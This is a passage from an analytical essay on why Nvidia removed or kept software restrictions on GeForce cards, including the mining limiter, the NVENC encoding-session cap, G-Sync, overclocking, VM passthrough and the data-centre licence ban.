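The Merge explains why Nvidia no longer needed the limiter, but not why the company removed it. Software companies often leave useless code in place for years, so Nvidia must have had some further reason, although a small one would have been enough once the limiter was useless.

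Nvidia plausibly removed the limiter to avoid the work of maintaining it. The company had to make sure that each new driver recognised mining without slowing down games, and it had to respond to new workarounds. Geeks3D's *NVIDIA GeForce 522.25 WHQL Graphics Driver Released with RTX 4090 support* places the driver in a new family, R520, with version numbers from 520 to 524. The Linux driver without the limiter, 520.56.06, falls in the same range. A new driver family is a natural time to remove old code, and PC Gamer also thought that Nvidia was removing surplus code.

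There is no direct evidence of how burdensome this upkeep was. A reader of TechPowerUp's report argued that the check would have had almost no effect on a card's performance, since drivers already contain thousands of other checks. If so, removing it would mostly have saved engineers' time. Nvidia had done this work for a year and a half while people were still mining Ethereum, so upkeep can explain the removal only in combination with the Merge.

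### Did Nvidia want miners to buy its leftover cards?

Nvidia may also have removed the limiter to sell leftover RTX 30 cards. TechPowerUp's report on the new driver called the removal a "last-ditch effort to clear inventory." Digital Trends found this believable because the expensive RTX 4090 had just come out while shops still had plenty of the older cards, but it also thought Nvidia might only be removing something obsolete.

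Nvidia certainly had a surplus. On 8 August 2022 NVIDIA (2022) warned investors that revenue for the quarter to July would be about $6.7 billion, well below the $8.1 billion it had forecast in May, mainly because of weak gaming sales. Gaming revenue fell again in the next quarter:

| Quarter | Gaming revenue | Nvidia's inventory at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| To 1 May 2022 | $3.62 billion | $3.16 billion |
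| To 31 July 2022 | $2.04 billion | $3.89 billion |
| To 30 October 2022 | $1.57 billion | $4.45 billion |

In August Nvidia also took a charge of $1.22 billion, mainly for data-centre and gaming products that it no longer expected to sell. About $570 million was for stock it already held. The other $650 million was for supplies it had agreed to buy but no longer needed, and for penalties for cancelling or underusing orders. Kress told analysts that Nvidia had made these commitments during the severe shortages of the previous year.

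A second charge, of $702 million in November, is much weaker evidence of leftover gaming cards, because Nvidia attributed most of it to lower demand for data-centre products in China. Nvidia also said that its inventory rose that quarter mainly because of supplies of its new data-centre and gaming chips, so the growing total in the table doesn't mean that RTX 30 cards were piling up in its own warehouses.

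Distributors and retailers held many of the unsold cards. On the August call, Nvidia's executives said they were shipping far fewer gaming products than customers were buying, so that sellers could run down their stock, and were helping sellers cut prices before the new generation arrived. Kress expected customers to buy about $5 billion of gaming products over the two quarters to October. Nvidia's gaming revenue for that period was $3.6 billion. If the two figures are comparable, sellers' stock shrank by around $1.4 billion, and the plan didn't depend on bringing miners back.

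By then, miners were adding to the supply of cards. In November Nvidia said the Merge had made GPUs less useful for mining, which might have increased sales of used cards and reduced demand for some of its new ones, particularly cheaper models. In August it had been unable to say how much of the fall in gaming demand was due to mining. Both reports put more weight on the weak economy, and the November one also mentioned lockdowns in China. Revenue from professional cards, which miners had little reason to buy, fell by 60% in the quarter to October, so Ethereum was not the only problem.

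PC Gamer wrote that it made "little to no sense" for Nvidia to have removed the limiter to sell old stock to miners. Mining had been hard to profit from for much of 2022, even before the Merge, and few miners were left to buy cards. Despite its remark about clearing inventory, TechPowerUp agreed that sales were unlikely to improve, noting that miners who could already get past the limiter were selling their cards. Since these miners were selling cards that already ran at full speed, removing the limiter was unlikely to persuade others to buy new ones.

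Although removing the limiter would have been a poor way to sell cards, Nvidia may still have hoped it would help. The removal cost Nvidia very little, and a company with a large surplus might try something that would sell only a few thousand cards. Some buyers might also have mined at a loss because they expected prices to recover, or might have wanted a card that could mine again one day.

The timing is a better objection. If Nvidia had wanted miners to absorb its surplus, it should have removed the limiter before the Merge, when a card could still mine Ethereum, and announced the change so that buyers knew about it. It did neither. Nvidia may have hoped for a few extra sales in October, but that was probably not its main reason for removing the limiter.

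### Did the limiter cost Nvidia revenue?

During the 2021 shortage, somebody else would buy any card a miner passed up. By late May 2022, when Nvidia repaired the limiter, supply had improved a great deal and prices were falling. From then until the Merge, Nvidia could lose a sale if a miner decided against a GeForce card.

Nvidia kept the limiter throughout those months and removed it only after the Merge, when there was hardly any mining revenue left to win back. A company trying to recover lost sales would have removed it before the Merge. This timing is the main reason to think Nvidia dropped the limiter because it no longer served a purpose.

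Those months were a weak test of Nvidia's commitment to the limiter, though, because removing it that summer would probably have brought in little extra money. When Nvidia repaired the limiter in May, it expected some decline in gaming revenue but not the 44% drop that followed. It announced the shortfall only 38 days before the Merge, and a miner who bought a card that late would have had just a few weeks to earn back its price. Mining profits were already low, and anyone who wanted to mine at full speed could use NiceHash's software with an older driver.

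## Why has Nvidia kept raising the video-encoding cap without removing it?

Nvidia removed the mining limiter in one step, about 20 months after introducing it. The cap on simultaneous video encodes is older and still applies to GeForce cards, though Nvidia has raised it four times since 2020, from 2 to 12. Nvidia hasn't explained this either, so its reasons have to be inferred from the details of the rule, the timing of the increases and the speed of the hardware.

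### What the encoder does, and who needs several encodes at once

One second of uncompressed video at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 60 frames per second takes up about 187 megabytes. Few internet connections could carry that, so a computer has to compress, or encode, video before streaming it. Nearly all Nvidia GPUs since the Kepler generation of 2012 have a separate circuit for this, called NVENC. It leaves the graphics cores free, so a player can record a game without slowing it down much.

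Each video that NVENC is compressing counts as one session. A streamer who broadcasts a game and also records it at higher quality needs two. A home media server needs one for every television or phone that can't play a stored film as it is. Live producers may need many more. In *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes* (2025), the software company vMix reached 12 by running several recordings and outgoing streams together. Businesses can need a session for every customer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs*, Nvidia aims its professional and data-centre cards at services that stream video, games or whole desktops.

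A single NVENC circuit can handle many sessions because it switches between them with almost no delay. Its speed and the available memory set the practical limit. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Session count limitation for NVENC (No Maxwell GPUs with 2+ NEVENC sessions?)*, a user reported running 25 sessions at once on a Quadro K4200, a professional card without the cap. The card could encode only 240 frames per second in total, so each video got fewer than 10. At 30 frames per second, a common rate for live video, it could have handled eight sessions.

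### One cap for the whole computer

Nvidia's licensing policy for NVENC divides GPUs into two groups. "Qualified" GPUs, which include most professional and data-centre cards, can run as many encoding sessions as their encoders and memory allow. "Non-qualified" GPUs are GeForce cards and some cheap professional ones, and all the non-qualified GPUs in one computer share a single cap on sessions.

NVIDIA (2020) gave the example of a computer with one qualified card and three GeForce cards, when the cap was 3. If the qualified card could handle N sessions, the computer could run N + 3. NVIDIA's current application note uses the same example, but the total is now N + 12. A fourth GeForce card would not add any sessions.

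Developers found by experiment that the cap applied to the whole system, not to each card. In *Quadro vs GeForce for Parallel Encoding*, a user with two Titan Xp cards expected to run four sessions under the old two-session cap, but one session ran on each card and the third failed. On a single card, the driver had reported a lack of memory at any video resolution, and the user wondered whether that was a bug. Another developer had two GeForce 690 cards with two GPUs each, and could run only two sessions across all four GPUs.

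The cap was stricter under version 5 of Nvidia's video software development kit (SDK), when one low-end card limited the whole computer to two sessions, even if the computer also had a high-end card. A user in *Session count limitation for NVENC* welcomed version 6 because it changed the total to N + 2. Another user recalled that NVENC had originally required a licence key, and that a special key had let a GeForce GTX 750 Ti run more than two sessions. If this recollection is right, Nvidia introduced the cap when it dropped the key so that anyone could use NVENC.

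### From 2 to 12

Nvidia publishes the cap in its application notes and in an online support matrix, a table of what each GPU can encode. The cap was still 3 in NVIDIA (2021) and in the November 2022 note. It had risen to 5 in the May 2023 note and to 8 in the March 2024 note (NVIDIA, 2024).

| Cap on GeForce sessions per computer | When it applied from | Where Nvidia published it |
|---|---|---|
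| 2 | Before 2020 | Application notes for SDK versions 6 to 8 |
| 3 | By July 2020 | Application note for SDK 10.0 |
| 5 | March 2023 | Support matrix, then the application note of May 2023 |
| 8 | By March 2024, perhaps January | Application note of March 2024 |
| 12 | December 2025 | Support matrix, then the current application note |

Nvidia does not seem to have changed the cap since. Its *Read Me* for SDK 13.1 still lists a cap of 12 for computers with GeForce cards.

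Nvidia made most of these changes without telling customers. In 2020 it did write in the application note that the licensing policy had changed, but it gave no reason, and Techgage described the increase as quiet. In *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams*, Sims dated the 2023 increase by comparing the support matrix with a copy archived on 18 March, and thought driver 531.41 had probably brought the change. TechPowerUp (2023) had reported the increase by 26 March.

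Nvidia released driver 591.44 on 4 December 2025, according to Warp2Search's *NVIDIA GeForce Game Ready Driver 591.44 for Windows released* (2025). Almost two weeks later, Kayo33 (2025) told vMix users in *Number of NVENC sessions* that the support matrix now listed a cap of 12 sessions. vMix's staff confirmed the new cap on an RTX 5070 with driver 591.44 and found no mention of it in the release notes. They did not test the previous driver, so the cap may have risen slightly earlier.

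These increases also applied to cards that people had owned for years. The GTX 750 Ti could run two sessions in the early forum tests, and Sims listed it as allowing five in 2023. Tom's Hardware found that the change covered dozens of models from roughly the previous eight years. A driver can't add circuits to a card, so the hardware must already have been able to run the extra sessions.

Sims reported that when the cap on GeForce cards rose to 5 in March 2023, professional cards with a cap of 3 stayed at 3. In its note two months later, Nvidia gave 5 as the cap for all non-qualified GPUs, so it had either raised the cap on those professional cards by then or left out the exception. The initial difference suggests that Nvidia had GeForce customers in mind when it raised the cap.

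### What prompted the increases?

Faster hardware explains little of the increase in the cap. In 2020 Nvidia measured 323 frames per second from each encoder on Pascal, its 2016 generation, at a fairly high-quality setting. Pascal's GP104 chip, used in the GeForce GTX 1080, has two encoders, so it could handle about 21 videos at once at 30 frames per second. That was seven times the cap, which Nvidia had just raised to 3.

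Competition is a more plausible explanation, especially for the 2023 increase. Techgage believed in 2020 that AMD's limits were already higher than Nvidia's. In 2022 Intel began selling its Arc graphics cards. Like the latest cards from AMD and Nvidia, they could encode video in AV1, a newer and more efficient format. A reader of Tom's Hardware's article suggested that Nvidia had noticed how badly its capped cards compared with Intel's, which were cheaper and had no artificial limit.

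But Intel had offered an alternative for much longer. The developer who started the *Session count limitation* thread had already built a system for many parallel streams on the graphics built into Intel's processors. He was considering Nvidia because he couldn't add more Intel GPUs to the same machine, a drawback that Arc cards removed. But a customer like him would have gained almost nothing from Nvidia's higher cap, which rose from three sessions to five even for a computer full of GeForce cards. If Nvidia was responding to Intel and AMD, it was competing for streamers and home users with one card.

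Those users also had more uses for sessions. When the cap rose to 3, TechPowerUp explained that three programs could now use the encoder at once, or a video editor such as Adobe's Premiere Pro could use several sessions itself. Another reader of Tom's Hardware's article said the cap later rose to 5 because of Windows, whose background game recording often occupied a session. The streaming program OBS needs two more to broadcast and record at the same time. Those three sessions would have been a good reason to raise the cap from 2 to 3, but they don't explain the rise to 5.

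In 2023 Nvidia gave developers a new way to use several sessions at once, a sample program released with SDK 12.1 that cuts one video into sections, encodes them separately and joins the results. This makes converting a file faster on a card with several encoders. The SDK's application note gave the cap as 5, but the top cards had only two or three encoders, so the program alone didn't require a cap that high.

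The best evidence that new applications mattered comes from January 2024. The livestreaming site Twitch converted popular channels into several resolutions so that viewers with slow connections could watch without interruptions, but many smaller channels could offer only one. In *Twitch, OBS and NVIDIA to Release Multi-Encode Livestreaming*, Delgado announced on Nvidia's blog that a streamer's own GeForce card would be able to produce the different versions. The card would send three at first, and testers could try up to five in the following months.

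Nvidia may have raised the cap from 5 to 8 to support multi-encode livestreaming, whose announcement TechPowerUp covered on 8 January in *Twitch, OBS and NVIDIA to Release Multi-Encode Livestreaming* (2024). Under the old cap, someone sending five versions of a broadcast would have had no session left to record it, while the new cap left three. Nvidia had raised the cap by March, and a user of the media-server program Emby, citing Wikipedia, dated the increase to January. The feature also worked on older GTX cards, which would explain why Nvidia didn't reserve the higher cap for its newest products. Delgado did not mention the cap, so the link is inferred from the number of sessions and the timing, which both fit.

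No comparable application explains the increase to 12 encoding sessions. vMix had to add one output after another to use all 12, and few streamers would do that.

Owners could also get around the cap with an unofficial patch. Sims dated it to 2021, but in 2020 Techgage had already mentioned modified drivers that unlocked extra sessions. In *nvidia geforce gpus now support up to 8 concurrent encoding sessions*, a thread on Emby's forum, arche (2024) described patching a card for years before learning that the official cap had risen to 8. Others in the thread concluded that Nvidia had given up fighting the patch. The patch was fairly well known by then, as *News Posts matching #NVENC* shows that TechPowerUp's tool for installing Nvidia drivers offered it as an option and eventually stopped calling it experimental.

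The patch reduced what Nvidia could gain from a low cap, because hobbyists who might have bought a professional card could patch a GeForce card instead. But the patch doesn't explain why Nvidia raised the cap from 3 to 5 and then to 8, since it removed the cap altogether. Nvidia also doesn't seem to have tried very hard to stop the patch. In 2021 Nvidia designed the mining limiter so that cards would reject an edited driver, yet in 2023 the patch's developers were still supporting the latest drivers. Nvidia may have decided that stopping the people who used the patch wasn't worth the effort.

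Workstation cards have also become a much smaller part of Nvidia's business, as sales of data-centre GPUs for AI have overtaken everything else. In 2020 Techgage warned that raising the cap again would reduce sales of cheap Quadro cards, and expected Nvidia to need a compelling reason to do it. Nvidia has since raised the cap three more times. Losing some of those sales would matter less to the company now, but it still has no reason to give up the profit for nothing. Nvidia also sells data-centre cards for video, such as the L40, which have no session cap, so the GeForce cap protects sales of those cards too.

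Nvidia probably raised the cap because ordinary GeForce owners found uses for more sessions, and because competition and the patch made a low cap less worthwhile. This explanation fits the 2020 and 2024 increases best. For 2025, it relies on guessing that Nvidia wanted to leave some room for future uses.

### Who still runs into a cap of 12?

Most people with one GeForce card no longer do. Nvidia's current application note gives the speed of one encoder at various settings, and its *New GeForce RTX 50 Series GPUs Double Creative Performance* gives the number of encoders on each card. Multiplying the two shows roughly how many videos a card could encode live without the cap. These estimates are for 1920 × 1080 video in the common H.264 format. They assume that every card's encoders run as fast as those on the RTX 5070 Ti that Nvidia tested, and that memory doesn't run out first.

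| Setting and frame rate | RTX 5070 (1 encoder) | RTX 5080 (2 encoders) | RTX 5090 (3 encoders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest, 30 fps | 31 | 63 | 94 |
| Fastest, 60 fps | 15 | 31 | 47 |
| Balanced, 30 fps | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| Balanced, 60 fps | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Best quality, 30 fps | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Best quality, 60 fps | 3 | 7 | 11 |

Streaming games at 60 frames per second with balanced settings would overload an RTX 5070 at six simultaneous videos, well below the cap of 12. An RTX 5090 could handle 15, so the cap would block three. At 4K, which has four times as many pixels, even the RTX 5090 could manage only about eight balanced streams at 30 frames per second. vMix advised its users not to expect 12 high-resolution encodes from an old RTX 2060.

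The cap no longer limits most home media servers either. In 2023, an RTX 3060 owner complained in the comments on Tom's Hardware's article that the card could theoretically convert ten 4K films to 1080p at once, but the cap limited it to five. A cap of 12 wouldn't affect that server. One user on Emby's forum already found eight simultaneous encodes more than enough, and expected to run out of televisions or network bandwidth first.

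People converting stored files have even less to gain from a higher cap. They need the whole batch to finish quickly, but the individual videos don't have to keep up with live playback, and a few sessions can keep all the encoders on a card busy.

The cap still matters a lot to anyone who wants many small or low-quality streams from one card. A 512 × 512 video has an eighth of the pixels of a 1080p one, so the encoder can handle far more streams at that size, but each counts as a full session.

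The cap matters most to businesses that put several cards in one computer. Four RTX 5090s could encode about 126 balanced 1080p streams at 30 frames per second, but the cap limits them to 12 in total. A company that wanted all 126 would have to spread them over 11 computers or buy qualified cards. In *Video Encode and Decode GPU Support Matrix*, another developer-forum thread, a user with two Quadro RTX 8000 cards in a server was disappointed to get no more than 14 signals on each. That was still 28 in total, while two GeForce cards would stop at 12. With a single card, the limits would have been 14 and 12. Tom's Hardware gave a range of 11 to 17 sessions for professional cards in 2023, so Nvidia's latest cap allows about as many sessions as one such card could run then.

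### Why keep a cap at all?

A cap could keep customers from overloading their cards, but Nvidia's is poorly suited to that purpose. Once an encoder is full, each extra live video slows down the others, and too many will make all of them stutter. A limit meant to prevent this would depend on the number of encoders and the size of each video, yet Nvidia's cap is the same for a card with one encoder as for four cards with 12 between them. It also doesn't apply to qualified cards, which are just as easy to overload, as the K4200's owner did with 25 sessions.

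Price discrimination explains these details much better, since the cap mainly affects companies that would otherwise run a video service on several cheap GeForce cards. Nvidia doesn't publish how many professional and data-centre cards it sells because of the cap, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Even a small benefit could justify keeping the cap, though, because it probably costs Nvidia very little. The driver only has to count sessions, while the mining limiter had to work out what a program was for.

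The patch has a limited effect on this arrangement because businesses have more reason than hobbyists to avoid it. A hobbyist can put up with reapplying it after each driver update, but a business would rely on unpaid developers to keep up with Nvidia, and on modified software that Nvidia doesn't support. A business might also worry about the law, because a copy of the SDK's licence in NuGet's *nvenc 12.2.72 License Info* forbids developers to bypass "any technical limitation" in the SDK. It is unclear whether that covers a limit in the driver.

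Nvidia could help these businesses by applying the cap to each card separately. A computer with four GeForce cards could then run 48 sessions, and nothing would change for people with one card. Nvidia has revised the cap four times since 2020, and each time it has kept applying it to all the GeForce cards in a computer combined.

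## What other limits has Nvidia lifted, and what pushed it?

Competition and customers' wishes probably both contributed to the rising encoding cap, but Nvidia raised it so quietly that it's hard to tell how much each mattered. Changes to four other limits are easier to explain because Nvidia announced them and people recorded what else was happening at the time. AMD was competing hard with Nvidia in two of these cases, laptop owners were furious in a third, and there was no obvious new pressure in the fourth.

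### Professional speed on the Titan Xp

The Titan Xp, which cost $1,199, was Nvidia's fastest consumer card in 2017, but its driver limited its speed in some professional programs. LaptopMedia's *NVIDIA updates Titan Xp's driver to improve performance* placed the card between the GeForce line and the professional Quadro line, and noted that it lacked the drivers that let Quadro cards reach their full speed.

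Nvidia released a beta driver, 385.12, around the end of July. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Unlocks Certain Professional Features for TITAN Xp Through Driver Update* (2017) reported on 1 August that Nvidia promised up to three times the performance in programs such as Maya, which artists use for 3D animation. Techgage tested the Titan Xp before and after the update. With the new driver, it matched the Quadro P6000, a professional card, in a benchmark that simulates ordinary work in Maya. The hardware had not changed, so the Titan Xp must already have been capable of this speed.

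It is less certain whether Nvidia had slowed the card on purpose. KitGuru's *Nvidia launches driver update to boost Titan Xp performance in professional apps* concluded that it had, to protect Quadro sales, and Fudzilla said Nvidia had previously kept the new features for Quadro cards. But Techgage found that the new driver was slower than the old one in a second benchmark, which measures only how quickly Maya redraws the scene on screen. Removing a lock should not slow anything down, so Nvidia had probably changed other things in the driver too. Both benchmarks used versions of Maya that were several years old, which Techgage thought might have contributed to the difference.

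AMD had recently introduced the Radeon Vega Frontier Edition, which cost about $200 less than the Titan Xp and also appealed to people who wanted professional performance without paying for a full workstation card. In the two days before KitGuru's article, AMD had also launched its RX Vega gaming cards and new Radeon Pro cards. KitGuru, TechPowerUp and Fudzilla all saw the driver as Nvidia's answer to AMD. Wccftech published a user's tests in which the new driver let even the older Titan X, which the Titan Xp had replaced, beat the Frontier Edition.

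As far as these reports show, Nvidia did not mention AMD as a reason, so the evidence for a link is the timing, which is unusually close. Nvidia could hardly have written and tested the driver in two days, but it could have prepared it earlier and released it when AMD was in the news.

### Variable refresh rate on other companies' monitors

The G-Sync case also involved AMD, but the pressure built up over years. A game produces frames at irregular intervals, while an ordinary monitor redraws its picture at a fixed rate. The monitor may therefore show parts of two frames at once, which looks like a tear across the picture. The graphics card can prevent this by holding frames back, but the game then responds more slowly to the player. With variable refresh rate (VRR), the monitor instead redraws when each frame arrives.

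Nvidia introduced G-Sync, its version of VRR, in 2013 for monitors that contained an Nvidia processor. VESA, the standards body behind the DisplayPort connection, later added its own version, Adaptive-Sync, which monitor makers could use without paying royalties. AMD, which called its version FreeSync, was the only graphics card maker to support Adaptive-Sync until 2019 (Smith, *NVIDIA To Officially Support VESA Adaptive Sync (FreeSync) Under "G-Sync Compatible" Branding*, 2019). GeForce owners who wanted VRR had to buy a G-Sync monitor, which typically cost more (Techyes, *Nvidia will bring G-Sync support to some FreeSync monitors*, 2019).

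At the CES trade show in January 2019, Nvidia announced that GeForce cards would support Adaptive-Sync monitors from 15 January. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches GeForce Game Ready 417.71 WHQL Drivers Supporting AMD FreeSync Monitors* confirmed that the driver arrived on time. It worked with the GTX 10 series as well as the new RTX 20 series, so only the driver had prevented cards sold since 2016 from using Adaptive-Sync.

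Nvidia's explanation was that VRR worked much better on some monitors than on others, so it would test them and switch the feature on automatically for those that passed (NVIDIA, 2019). Only 12 of the 400 models it had tested had passed. NVIDIA's *G-SYNC Compatible Monitors and BFGD* (2019) states that a monitor must not flicker, go blank or show ghost images, and that its highest refresh rate must be at least 2.4 times its lowest.

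The 2.4 rule concerns games that run slower than the monitor's lowest refresh rate. The monitor can still stay in sync by showing each frame twice, if it is fast enough. A monitor with a range of 60 to 144 Hz can show a game running at 50 frames per second by redrawing 100 times per second. One with a range of 48 to 75 Hz can't do this at 40 frames per second, because it would have to redraw 80 times per second.

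Many Adaptive-Sync monitors therefore fell short of Nvidia's standard. This justifies testing monitors, but not blocking VRR on those that failed or hadn't been tested. The same driver let owners turn on VRR for these monitors, with a warning that it might work only partly or not at all, and Nvidia could have offered that option years earlier.

The growing number of Adaptive-Sync monitors is a better explanation. In *NVIDIA G-SYNC now Supports FreeSync/VESA Adaptive-Sync Technology* (2019), TechPowerUp counted more than 550 Adaptive-Sync models, far more than had G-Sync, and thought Nvidia had finally noticed. When few such monitors existed, the restriction encouraged GeForce owners to buy G-Sync monitors. Once Adaptive-Sync monitors were common, it also gave their owners a reason to buy an AMD card. Nvidia was then in the slump that followed the first mining boom, so it may have been particularly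 keen to remove obstacles to GeForce sales, but that is a guess from the date.

### Overclocking on laptops

In early 2015 Nvidia came under pressure from its customers. Many owners of gaming laptops with GTX 900M chips were overclocking the chips. On 12 February, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Disables GeForce GTX 900M Mobile GPU Overclocking with Driver Update* (2015) reported that driver 347.29 had returned them to their standard speed and blocked overclocking programs.

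According to PC Gamer, Nvidia representative Manuel Guzman told users on the company's forum that it had disabled overclocking intentionally. He wrote that laptops were not designed for overclocking, that it could seriously damage them, and that a bug in earlier drivers had made it possible on some machines. According to HotHardware's *Newest GeForce GTX 900M Drivers Disable Overclocking, Users Grab Pitchforks*, Nvidia told customers not to expect the feature back.

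Guzman's technical point was reasonable, since overclocking produces more heat and laptops have little room for cooling. But it didn't apply to every laptop. TechSpot's *Nvidia removes overclocking from 900M mobile GPUs* noted that some had been advertised as overclockable, so their buyers had lost a feature they had paid for.

Nvidia gave in on 19 February, a week after TechPowerUp's report. CIO's *Nvidia will bring back mobile 900M graphics overclocking* (2015) reported that a driver in March would restore overclocking. Nvidia suggested that owners go back to driver 344.75 until then. TechSpot and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reverses decision to disable overclocking on GTX 900M after gamer outrage* (2015) both attributed the reversal to the backlash. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that AMD influenced the Titan Xp driver, because laptops were no better at cooling than a week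 earlier, but Nvidia's customers were angrier. Nvidia also needed to repair goodwill because it was already in a controversy over its desktop GTX 970 card.

Overclocking returned with driver 347.88, according to a TechPowerUp article that erek quoted on a hardware forum. But on 22 May, Martin (2015) reported in *Nvidia re-disables GTX 900M overclocking with latest drivers* that the newest drivers had disabled it again. The backlash had got the limit lifted within weeks, but it stayed lifted for only about two months.

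It's also unclear whether this limit ever had much to do with sales. HotHardware wrote that the overclockers included many people who had bought high-end chips such as the GTX 980M. They had little left to upgrade to, so blocking overclocking was unlikely to make them buy a faster chip instead. Fewer broken laptops would have been a more direct benefit, mainly to the laptop makers that were Nvidia's customers.

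### GeForce cards in virtual machines

Linux users can run Windows in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and give it its own graphics card so that Windows games run properly. This technique is called passthrough. GeForce cards stopped working this way with driver 337.88. Williamson (2014), in *Does my graphics card ROM support EFI?*, explained that the driver checked for KVM, the virtualisation software built into Linux, and shut down if it found it. Windows then reported error Code 43.

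Williamson wrote that Nvidia called this an unintentional bug but had no plans to fix it. Users soon learned to hide KVM from the driver. Driver 344.11 then also reacted to features that KVM used to make Windows run faster, so users had to turn those off, which slowed the virtual machine.

In *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs*, StorageReview did not believe that the error was a bug. The error never appeared on Nvidia's professional Quadro and Tesla cards, and StorageReview thought Nvidia was protecting their sales. A customer who complained on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Code 43 "known bug" with Windows driver under KVM/Qemu*, assumed that Nvidia had left the problem alone to keep cheap cards out of data centres. He used his card for engineering design and a little gaming, so he might otherwise have bought a Quadro.

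Passthrough was also an official selling point of the more expensive cards. Red Hat's *Assigning GPU Devices*, a guide for its business version of Linux, listed Tesla cards and Quadro models from the 2000 series upwards as supported. Nvidia never confirmed a commercial motive in these accounts, but the bug looks more like a policy because it affected only the cheaper cards and became harder to avoid after people found a way around it.

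Nvidia lifted the block with driver 465.89, which StorageReview dated to 30 March 2021. Nvidia wrote in its post about the driver that Linux users could now play Windows-only games in a virtual machine and that developers could test software for both systems on one computer. It called the feature a beta but offered it on desktop cards as old as the 2012 Kepler generation. StorageReview commented that Nvidia had merely unlocked something that had existed for a long time.

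Linux users had wanted these things for years, so that demand doesn't explain why Nvidia acted in 2021. Competition doesn't explain it either, because AMD had already had this advantage for more than six years. When Williamson ran two virtual machines side by side in August 2014, one with a Radeon card and one with a GeForce, only the GeForce needed KVM to be hidden. In March 2021 Nvidia also could not make enough GeForce cards to meet demand, so it did not need Linux users to buy more of them.

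A more likely explanation is that the block had become nearly useless to Nvidia. Hobbyists could already get around it, and Nvidia kept the restriction that mattered more to businesses. Casas's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards* reproduced a support article in which Nvidia said that a GeForce card could serve only one virtual machine. That was enough for a gamer running Windows, but customers who wanted to share a card among several virtual machines, such as companies providing virtual desktops for their staff, still had to buy a professional or data-centre model.

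StorageReview also described an unofficial tool that unlocked GPU sharing on some GeForce cards. The tool showed that this limit, too, was partly imposed by software, but Nvidia didn't lift it.

### What did Nvidia give up?

Nvidia has not published how much revenue any of these changes cost it. The amounts depend on what customers would have done if the limits had stayed. Simple arithmetic shows why a rival can make such a limit unprofitable.

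Suppose that everyone in a group of customers would buy a Titan if it ran professional software at full speed. If Nvidia limits the card, a share u of them buys a Quadro instead, a share d buys from AMD and the rest still buy the Titan. Write Q for Nvidia's profit on a Quadro and T for its profit on a Titan. The limit pays only if

u × (Q − T) > d × T.

The left side is the extra profit from customers who move up to a Quadro, and the right side is the profit lost on those who leave. With invented profits of $3,000 on a Quadro and $600 on a Titan, and 10% of customers moving up, the left side is $240 per customer in the group. The limit loses Nvidia money once more than 40% go to AMD. Few would leave if AMD had no good alternative, so the limit would stay profitable.

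The Vega Frontier Edition gave these customers such an alternative. Nvidia probably lost some Quadro sales by speeding up the Titan Xp, but it might have lost some of those to AMD anyway. It kept the loss small by aiming the improvement at its most expensive consumer card. LaptopMedia noted that any GeForce owner could install driver 385.12, but expected that owners of other cards would probably gain nothing.

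By supporting Adaptive-Sync monitors, Nvidia risked income from the G-Sync processors it put in monitors and gave up a hold on its customers. Owners of G-Sync monitors had to keep buying GeForce cards to use VRR, while owners of Adaptive-Sync monitors could now choose Nvidia or AMD. In return, Nvidia could sell cards to owners of hundreds of monitor models that had previously favoured AMD. It also kept selling its own processor for more expensive monitors, promising that these monitors would pass over 300 image-quality tests and vary their refresh rate down to 1 Hz. NVIDIA's *New Game Driver Introduces Support For RTX 2060 and G-SYNC Compatible Displays* (2019) recommended the newly supported monitors to people who wanted "an entry level VRR experience".

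Allowing passthrough probably cost Nvidia less than either of these changes. The only sales it likely lost were of Quadro cards to people who needed a single virtual machine and didn't want to rely on a workaround. Restoring overclocking cost it no obvious sales, though it may have meant more repairs for laptop makers.

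## Which limits has Nvidia kept, and what separates them from those it lifted?

Since 2021 a GeForce card has been able to serve one virtual machine, but Nvidia still doesn't let several virtual machines share one card. Most of the other limits it has kept also matter little to someone with one gaming card, but a lot to a company that might otherwise run its business on cheap cards.

### Gaming cards in data centres

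By 2017 deep learning had made GeForce cards attractive to companies that Nvidia wanted as customers for its data-centre GPUs, then called Tesla. Around the end of that year, Nvidia added a sentence to the driver licence for GeForce and Titan cards saying that the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing (The Register, 2018). The cards would still work in a data centre, but running them there would breach the licence.

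Nvidia said it had not built these cards for data centres. DatacenterDynamics noted that many people suspected it of protecting sales of its similar but more expensive Tesla line. Nvidia's explanation has some substance, because a gaming card's cooler works better in a roomy PC than in a crowded server. But mining farms also pack cards closely and run them day and night, and Nvidia exempted them. Reliability does matter less to miners, who lose only a single guess if a card makes a mistake. Still, the commercial explanation for the exemption is simpler, because miners would not have bought Tesla cards, and banning them would have cost Nvidia GeForce sales for no gain.

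Nvidia's current driver licence, dated 25 February 2025, still contains the ban on data centre use but no longer makes an exception for blockchain. An older GeForce licence on Nvidia's website still includes the exception. Its removal probably affected few customers, since Ethereum mining had ended more than two years before the date of the current licence.

Neither licence defines a data centre, so it is unclear whether a university's server room counts. Under the current licence, a breach ends the licence automatically, and the customer must stop using the driver and destroy all copies. Customers must also give Nvidia any information it reasonably requests to check compliance. If Nvidia ignores a breach, it can still act on it later. These terms let Nvidia keep the ban with almost no effort or expense.

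*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that some buyers have connected large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. The paper suggests that technology for monitoring how customers use chips could benefit chipmakers by helping them keep each product in its intended market.

Prices give a rough idea of what the ban is worth to Nvidia. At the RTX 5090's launch price and the RTX PRO 5500's list price, a company that moves up to the professional card spends $16,000 more per card, while one that switches to another supplier takes away $1,999 in sales per card. The ban would therefore raise revenue even if seven companies left for every one that moved up. If the gaming card cost $5,000, as it might during the current memory shortage, the ban would still raise revenue if two companies left for every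 one that moved up, but not if three did. These are shop prices, and Nvidia receives only part of them.

### Slower arithmetic

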